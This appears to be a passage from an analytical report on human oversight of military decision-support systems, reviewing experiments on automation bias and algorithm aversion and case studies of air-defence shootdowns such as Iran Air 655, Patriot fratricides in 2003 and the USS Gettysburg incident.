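If failing to wake a commander during an attack would be 10,000 times as bad as waking her for nothing, she should be woken whenever the probability of an attack is above about 0.01 per cent, and the first alarm is enough to justify that. Launching missiles would require a probability above 90 per cent if launching at a country that had not attacked would be nine times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack. Two independent alarms leave the probability far below that.

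### When the reviewer and the machine disagree

An officer and a classifier must each decide whether an aircraft is hostile or civil. Suppose that the two are equally likely beforehand, that the officer is right with probability *h* and the classifier with probability *a* whichever kind of aircraft it is, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The classifier is right and the officer wrong with probability *a*(1 − *h*), and the reverse happens with probability *h*(1 − *a*). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the classifier is right:

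[*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*]

If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time and an officer is right 80 per cent of the time, there is a 69 per cent chance that the classifier is right when they disagree. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the officer should defer whenever the classifier is more accurate than she is, so her check changes nothing.

An officer can still add safety if she knows where the classifier is weak. Near a busy airport, the classifier might be right only 60 per cent of the time, while an officer who can see the aircraft's identification code is right 95 per cent of the time. If they disagree there, the classifier has only about a 7 per cent chance of being right.

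Her veto can also be useful when she is less accurate than the classifier. Suppose the classifier says "hostile", she says "civil", and shooting down an airliner would be four times as bad as letting an attacker through. The crew should then fire only if the chance that the aircraft is hostile is above 80 per cent. Because she disagrees with the classifier, that chance is only 69 per cent, so the crew should hold fire. If she had agreed, it would have been 97 per cent.

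An officer who must formally approve each action may have less influence on the outcome than that duty suggests. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives a way to calculate a person's unique contribution. When the person and the automation weigh errors similarly, that contribution depends mainly on their relative capabilities. In some configurations, it is the same whether the person must approve each action or only supervises, at least when time pressure is ignored.

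### Do people and machines together beat either alone?

Many arguments for human review assume that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On tasks that required a choice between fixed options, as approving a target does, the shortfall was 0.27.

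When people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made performance 0.54 worse than the AI's own. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as is usual with a human in the loop.

Two tasks from one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show the contrast. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If their errors were independent, either the person or the AI,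 or both, would have been right on about 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. Consistent with this explanation, people working with the AI came close to that maximum on birds but fell far below it on reviews.

Later evidence does not suggest that the shortfall was temporary. There had been some reason to think it might be, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect either way in its studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. That second estimate comes from only 54 experiments, and excluding outliers reduces it to 0.20. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers,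 so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

The experiments may also underrate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants received feedback on the right answers. When the AI explained its advice and participants got this feedback, human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the human or AI alone by 0.30, though the estimate is uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, the combinations fell short by 0.31. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could account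 for the gap. If feedback is the cause, the finding is discouraging for units that seldom learn whether their targets were correct.

These averages still do not measure safety, because most count every mistake equally. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) separates the opportunity in human review, meaning the cases where the person could correct the machine, from the risk, meaning the cases where the person could replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the officer in the earlier example, who catches 30 of 50 wrong targets, also rejects 10 per cent of the 950 correct ones, the share of correct decisions falls from 95 per cent to 88.5 per cent. In an experiment, she would count as making the system worse. Yet she has cut wrong strikes from 50 to 20, while rejecting 95 valid targets. Her review is worth having if a wrong strike is more than about three times as bad as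 a missed target.

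## What do experiments on military decisions show?

In a handful of experiments, people have identified enemy aircraft or approved strikes with a machine's advice. Some of the participants were soldiers or future officers. In a simulated drone war, people gave up their own judgement in most of the cases where a robot disagreed with them. By contrast, Israeli military personnel working with a replica of a real targeting system were warier of the machine than of human intelligence officers. The results differ partly because the experiments varied in what participants could check, how good they were at the task and what the researchers counted as reliance.

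### Telling friend from enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by details such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft. Each aircraft was partly hidden, and participants had seven or ten seconds to identify it. In most rounds an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

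Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with people's background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, and then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

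The evidence supports the curve better than it supports that interpretation. The curve plots how often people switched, and it counts a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one the same as the reverse. The rate alone therefore can't show whether 25 per cent is too high or 16 per cent is about right. A smaller analysis separated the two kinds of switch. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people judge when to accept its advice.

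The falling end of the curve also depends on relatively few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a zero-to-one index, and only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. The simple averages rise and fall as the fitted curve does, so the hump is probably real. But it amounts to a few percentage points, and it can't be used to decide how much an operator needs to know about AI.

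Performance in the practice rounds mattered about as much. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. The average participant got 2.65 of the five rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment from May 2025 that gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of those rounds and the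 public in 9.0 per cent. By the paper's count, both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public, and that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups. There is reasonable evidence for the conclusion about automation bias, but not for the one about algorithm aversion.

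The 3.9 per cent is 20 rounds out of 516, and the 9.0 per cent is 143 out of 1,592. Those totals cover every easier round with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and so nobody could have followed wrong advice. A statistical model in the paper uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. Its estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

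Even these rates include people the AI could not have misled, because they had already chosen the wrong answer. The fairest rate would count only rounds in which a participant was right and the AI then disagreed. The paper does not report that rate, but practice scores allow a rough estimate. Cadets were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds and the public in 52 per cent. If they did as well in the real rounds, wrong advice made cadets give up a right answer about 11 per cent of the time and the public about 35 per cent.

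| Rounds counted | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only those with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only those with wrong advice and a right first answer (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The last row is uncertain because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft. Still, the choice of denominator changes the result a good deal. Saying that wrong advice misled only 3.9 per cent of cadets understates how often it misled those who started with the right answer.

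The figure for aversion has a worse problem. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, and counts any failure to follow correct advice as aversion. If a cadet decides that an aircraft is hostile, the AI correctly agrees, and the cadet keeps her answer, she would count as averse because she did not switch.

Judging by the trial numbers, the researchers counted some responses as aversion even though the participants already agreed with the AI. The AI's advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, and the paper records aversion in 229 of these. At their practice accuracy, cadets would have started with a wrong answer, and so disagreed with the AI, in only about 60 of these rounds. Even if they had all been guessing, they would have disagreed with it in about 129. So at least 100 of the 229 "averse" responses, and probably about 170, must have come from cadets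 who already agreed with the AI. The same reasoning applies to the public, with 718 cases of aversion in roughly 796 rounds.

Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The measure also wrongly counts agreement with the AI as aversion. The study therefore gives no usable estimate of how often cadets reject good advice, and the similarity between the two groups (44.4 and 45.1 per cent) is weak evidence about whether training affects that rate.

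### Training or skill?

Wrong advice misled cadets less often. Kahn and colleagues lean towards crediting the cadets' training, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft.

A member of the public who got about half the practice rounds right had good reason to defer to an adviser that seemed likely to be more accurate, especially one described as extensively tested. The advice was right only half the time, but participants did not know that, and someone who was guessing lost nothing on average by following it. Cadets had more accuracy to lose and were right to defer less. If we judge people by what they could know beforehand, much of what the study calls automation bias in the public was a reasonable response to being bad at the task.

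The researchers adjusted for practice scores, which had no significant effect of their own, and the gap between the groups remained. But five practice rounds measure skill only crudely. Skill also affects this outcome in two opposite ways, because more accurate participants are less inclined to switch but more often have a right answer to switch away from. These effects could cancel out in the model, so the adjustment does not rule out skill as the explanation for the gap.

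The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were 72 per cent male and the public sample 43 per cent. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people became used to AI chatbots in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but a person's experience with AI may well affect whether they believe what an AI tells them about the aircraft.

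In the model, neither background in AI nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. This is some evidence against the idea that education about AI protected the cadets, because people with more of it would then be expected to resist wrong advice better. However, the model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it would have missed a hump like the one in the earlier study. Average trust in AI was also almost the same in the two groups, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from zero to one, although their behaviour differed.

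Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in testing, while the public sample switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be right under either description. An operator who believes test reports will have calibrated trust only if the reports are true.

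According to Defense One (2026), one of the study's hypotheses was that the pressures of battle would make soldiers more inclined to trust faulty advice. A 12-minute survey with a small bonus in course marks puts participants under little of that pressure.

### Whether to fire

Participants in the aircraft experiments only had to name what they saw. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), participants also had to decide whether to launch a missile. In the first experiment, 135 participants each completed 12 trials of a simulated drone mission. In each trial, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, and every image had a symbol marking it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion,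 which agreed or disagreed with theirs at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their decision on whether to kill went against their first identification in 61.9 per cent. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent at first to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or projected on a screen. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, participants also reversed themselves in most disagreements.

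On these averages, participants would have begun with about 72 right answers in every 100 disagreements. They then changed about 38 right answers to wrong ones and 20 wrong answers to right ones, which left them with about 54 right answers. They gave up about half of their right answers and seven in ten of their wrong ones, so they were not simply obeying and had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong. But they still lost almost twice as many right answers as they gained.

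Participants had some reason to change their answers. They never learned whether an answer was right, and on average they were only 55 per cent confident in their first identifications, although they did much better than chance. The robot said that it could make mistakes but that it was programmed to process images. It also disagreed with them half the time. When two judges whose errors are unrelated choose between two options, they disagree that often only if at least one of them is guessing. A participant who noticed this might easily have concluded that they were the one guessing, not the robot. But participants who thought the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often, so overtrust probably played a part.

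Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend their task to resemble real military targeting. By contrast, Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports their two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Some participants received intelligence about a target from the system and others from human analysts.

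In an outline of the University of Haifa project *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, researchers asked whether personnel would defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because of doubts about AI's limits and who would answer for its errors. Shereshevsky (2026) summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Personnel were more willing to approve strikes on information from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but he also calls this a single study with clear limitations.

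The researchers call the pattern algorithm aversion, but it could arise without any prejudice against machines. Suppose, for illustration, that personnel think an officer's information is right 90 per cent of the time and the system's 85 per cent. They might approve a strike that endangers few civilians if the target is at least 80 per cent likely to be genuine, but require 88 per cent if the strike endangers many. They would then accept both sources in the first case and only the officer's in the second. A small difference in perceived reliability would therefore produce a large difference in approvals when many civilians are at risk, which is where the study found one. More detail could close the gap because personnel could then judge the evidence instead of its source. Whether this counts as aversion depends on how reliable the system was and what personnel could know about it.

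The finding of no automation bias does not rule out overtrust in AI. The study compared trust in a machine with trust in people, and personnel may trust both too much. For example, if half of the proposed strikes from each source deserved approval, and personnel approved 70 per cent of those based on human intelligence and 60 per cent of those based on AI, they would trust the AI less but still approve too many of its targets. To test for overtrust, researchers would have to include targets they knew to be wrong and count how many the personnel rejected.

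A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, wondered whether personnel behaved differently because researchers were watching. They may have, because journalists and lawyers have publicly debated Israel's use of such systems since 2023, and participants may well have wanted to seem careful. That would not explain why additional detail closed the gap, unless the detail also made approval easier to defend.

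The Australian Army Research Centre describes a dispute about how decision-support systems affect soldiers' conduct. Optimists hope the systems will prevent mistakes that soldiers make when they are short of information and time, while pessimists fear that soldiers who can blame the software will take less care. The drone and targeting experiments are a poor test of that fear because nobody is held responsible for a simulated strike.

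### What officers say they trust

Several researchers have studied soldiers' reliance on AI by surveying their attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in nine imaginary military AI systems. He randomly varied nine features, including the systems' precision, their autonomy and how many civilians died when the army used them. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the system shared control, and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with average trust at 0.47 when deaths were highest.

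Lushenko takes these results to contradict scholars who claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results can't settle that dispute, because he asked officers what they would trust and gave them no advice to follow or reject. As Skitka's students showed, people may underrate an aid and still follow it. One officer told Lushenko, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." That officer might still approve a wrong target recommended by an AI at the end of a long shift. Low trust in a system that kills many civilians also isn't necessarily aversion to AI, since the officers may have disapproved only of the outcome.

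The survey is more useful as a guide, though a narrow one, to what officers want to know before they accept a system. An earlier account, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), says the sample was nearly 100 officers, who do not represent the US military as a whole. Lushenko also surveyed nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This is some reason not to generalise from the West Point cadets to young officers at large, although the West Point study measured behaviour rather than opinion.

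### Why the results differ

The most obvious possible explanation is that the stakes were high. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, and his experiment fits that view. Holbrook's participants, however, followed a robot's random advice even though they had just read about dead children. The two findings may be compatible, because Holbrook's participants were less likely to change their minds if they had first identified civilians than if they had first identified enemies. They seem to have been more reluctant to kill than to listen to the robot. The Israeli personnel could avoid both killing and relying on a machine by refusing a strike. If a targeting system advised them to call off a strike, high stakes might make them more willing to follow it. An experiment in which the system sometimes gave that advice would test this.

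Time pressure alone does not explain why people deferred to the adviser. The aircraft experiments allowed ten seconds at most, but Holbrook's participants deferred more often even though they could take as long as they liked over the final image. They could not check their answers because the symbol they were trying to remember had gone, whereas the features that settled the answer were visible in the easier aircraft rounds. The robot was also a more forceful adviser than a line of text. It spoke, gestured and reacted to each decision, and Jones and colleagues found that advice in a conversation persuades people more often than a bare statement does. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each of these factors mattered.

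Skill matters, but perhaps less than knowing how skilled one is. An operator who is good at a task but does not know it may defer as readily as one who is bad at it. Holbrook's participants were right 72 per cent of the time before they heard from the robot, close to the cadets' 77 per cent in practice. The cadets had received feedback after every practice round and could see that they were good at the task, while Holbrook's participants received no feedback. Holbrook's participants who stood by their answer against the robot had been 66 per cent confident in it on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who gave in.

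Some of what looks like deference to machines is deference to advice in general. The West Point cadets switched about as often when the advice came from a human analyst as when it came from an AI. In the nine-country survey, people switched most often for a human analyst when the adviser was extensively tested, but preferred the AI when it was still in testing. Holbrook's experiment did not compare the robot with a human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have resisted a colleague who disagreed with them at random.

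*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) also compared robot and human assistants, but over a much longer period. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command post, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. When the assistant recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing civilians, 48 per cent of the cadets changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for the robot and the human. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

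The dilemma had no correct answer, so this was not automation bias. Every cadet also received advice, so some might have changed their minds only because the researchers asked them again. But the assistant offered no new facts, and it is uncomfortable that so many future officers moved first one way and then the other. Tossell and colleagues did not include cadets who were new to the assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether three months of using it made cadets easier to persuade.

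It does come closer than the others to military work, in which people use the same system day after day. The aircraft experiments involved 10 scored decisions and Holbrook's involved 12. Their participants could not have developed the complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh observed, because the advice was wrong about half the time and never had a long run of successes.

Those participants also had to commit to an answer before hearing the advice, which probably made them more independent than an operator whose screen shows the machine's label from the start. It also meant that the researchers could not observe omission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, where participants who received no advice could not revise their answer.

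The experiments therefore mainly show how people treat a machine when they first use it and are paying attention. An officer who starts out as wary as the Israeli personnel could still become complacent after a few hundred uneventful approvals.

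## What went wrong when air defences shot down the wrong aircraft?

Air-defence crews have shot down airliners and friendly jets after believing incorrect information from a machine, and in other cases after ignoring correct information. In most experiments, participants can easily tell the machine's advice from the evidence against it, but a crew in combat may have only a minute or two to decide which of several displays and colleagues to believe.

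### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an Iran Air Airbus near the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to displays and missiles. Aegis recorded its data on tape, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the system's data at each second with the crew's memories. His findings are in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

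The tapes show clearly that the aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's air force, and climbed steadily along a civil air route. It also replied with a civil code when the ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) system queried it by radio. The missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, eight nautical miles from the ship. But key members of the crew believed that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending towards them and gaining speed.

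The mistake began with a real signal. One operator had a separate IFF display whose listening range did not follow a moving target. He selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas but did not move the range off the airfield for almost 90 seconds. His display then showed a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried signals unusually far. Aegis never attached the code to the airliner, and a colleague who queried the aircraft again received only a civil code. By then the operator had announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit.

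He had also looked at the airline schedule. Iran Air 655 was the only airliner due to leave Bandar Abbas that morning, but it took off 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him.

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was descending. The petty officer's console would have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on as fact, although his own console also showed the altitude. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who had reported to him. Rogers was watching large screens that could not display altitude as it changed.

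About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the impact. Rogers knew of the aircraft for roughly the last four minutes, and had 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and his decision to fire. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment off the consoles.

Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer, convinced he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer had called out the aircraft's decreasing distance and others had mistaken it for altitude. Several operators later remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired its missiles. According to the tapes, it did not pass that height until 33 seconds after a missile had hit it. Like the airline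 pilots in Mosier's simulator, the operators sincerely remembered evidence they could not have had when they made the decision.

Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* puts more of the blame on the equipment. By its account, the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 and the computer gave the old number to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. An airport's history page is weak authority, but Fogarty's timeline partly supports it. The airliner appears there first as 4474 and later as 4131. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly selected a track numbered 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it never exceeded about 385. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared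 the number 4131, but that does not exclude confusion over the old number.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have prevented the shot. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought that the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had still come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. But Rogers knew all of that when the aircraft was 20 miles away, where he had planned to fire, and he chose to wait. After that, the aircraft came closer and was reported to be descending, and nobody can now separate the effects of the two. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on Aegis, he "might not have engaged".

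The airliner's failure to answer the warnings was also weak evidence of its pilot's intentions. Some warnings went out on a military frequency, and the civil ones did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civil distress frequency. The ship's crew may have read more into his silence because, of the 150 challenges that US ships in the area issued in the month before, 125 had gone to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

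Aegis recorded that the aircraft was sending a civil code and climbing, but Kahn and colleagues go too far when they write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Any aircraft can send a civil code, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew had to judge for themselves whether the aircraft was civilian. They gave too much weight to one stray reading from a secondary display, an error that resembles automation bias. They then trusted what they heard from one another over the numbers on their consoles, which is closer to the reverse.

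### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot.

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed a battery to shoot at one in self-defence. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, so the crew saw a threat when the sensors had picked up a returning jet. The jet did not answer IFF queries, probably because of a power failure on board, according to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry. The board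 found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that they had trained on generic threats and had little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The F/A-18 case involved a misunderstanding about the system's mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's effort to improve its operators' vigilance after 2003. Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare.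 He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the false ballistic missile.

The second look could put a person back in control only if that person knew what the machine would do next. The officer gave an order that had a different effect from the one he intended. He did not defer to Patriot in the way that Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks that was unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do.

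The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. It found that the military IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radars did not share a single picture of the airspace, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Board also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would have suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war the batteries faced nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

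When real threats are rare, even a good system can have a high share of friendly aircraft among the targets it fires at. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only nine real missiles, so two of the 11 targets they fired at, or 18 per cent, were friendly. There were far more than 41,000 chances for error, because up to 60 batteries might each observe the same aircraft.

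All nine engagements of enemy missiles succeeded or probably succeeded, and none of those missiles caused damage. Switching off the automatic mode would have put that result at risk, because people are too slow to control each step of a ballistic-missile engagement. The Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, repairing IFF and connecting the batteries better.

### Who trusted Patriot too much?

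Writers often cite the two Patriot crews as examples of automation bias. Whether the crews were biased depends on what they could have known at the time. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their system had classified the aircraft as a threat, they had received no IFF reply, and they had poor links to other units. They could have waited, but their training gave them little reason to. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 may never have known that an aircraft was there.

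The Army had much better reasons for doubt. Hawley writes that an engineer told him the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorised Safeguard to begin, its computer controlled most of the battle. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and clutter, where a wrong classification is much more likely. The automatic mode also gave operators few opportunities to control an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use that mode.

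The Army changed its mind about the automatic mode during the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. In Hawley's words, the Army left the war "very full of itself". There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and similar incidents occurred in later tests. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against reliance on the mode, but the Army still reduced its crews' experience and training. A member of the 2003 investigating team read the paper 12 years after it was written and told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened.

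Hawley had an interest in being right, and his account is openly personal. But the Board independently reached compatible conclusions. The earlier near misses and tests were also warnings that no individual crew could have weighed. If anyone overtrusted Patriot in 2003, the strongest evidence points to the organisation that chose the system's operating mode, crews and training.

The Army has since accepted that the system is not always right. It added oversight to decisions to fire and teaches operators how to question a classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not substantially lengthened training. He doubts that more training would be enough, because people are very poor at staying vigilant when they almost never have to intervene.

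### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing US troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation.

Iran's civil aviation authority said in its final report, published in March 2021, that the crew had moved their launcher and had not realigned it with north. Directions on the operator's display were therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees, and an airliner climbing away from the airport looked like something approaching Tehran. The operator tried to contact his command centre, could not get through and fired without the approval he needed. An Iranian general had said soon after the shootdown that the operator had ten seconds to decide.

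Three months later, a Canadian government forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated. It did not accept the Iranian account as complete, because Iran had not adequately explained the misalignment, the misidentification or the failed communications, or shown the evidence behind its version. The team also held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open to civil flights on a night when they expected an attack.

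If the Iranian account is true, the radar detected a real aircraft but showed its direction wrongly because the launcher was misaligned. Looking more carefully at the same screen would have reinforced the operator's mistake. To catch it, he would have needed a source that did not depend on the launcher's alignment, such as the command centre or a list of departing flights. Closing the airspace would have prevented the deaths whether or not the account is true.

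### USS *Gettysburg*

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis ship like *Vincennes*, shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea as it was returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Both crew ejected and survived. The cruiser fired a second missile at another F/A-18, but the missile deactivated before impact.

The Navy released its investigation a year later. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch had taken over in the ship's combat centre while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know that the ship's IFF system had malfunctioned. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although the operators should have recognised them as friendly from "multiple data points".

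Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a data link between ships and aircraft also kept dropping out, and that the radars on the ship and on an early-warning aircraft had limits or faults. The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that night and then spent several hours defending itself against drones and cruise missiles. Soon after the shot, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

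A missing IFF reply means little when the equipment is broken. If friendly jets answer 95 per cent of queries and enemies never answer, silence multiplies by 20 the odds that a contact is hostile. But if the ship's IFF is not working at all, friends and enemies are equally silent, and the odds do not change. A watch that does not know about the fault will therefore mistake silence for strong evidence that the contact is hostile. Telling the new watch about the malfunction might have done more to prevent the shot than any general warning about automation.

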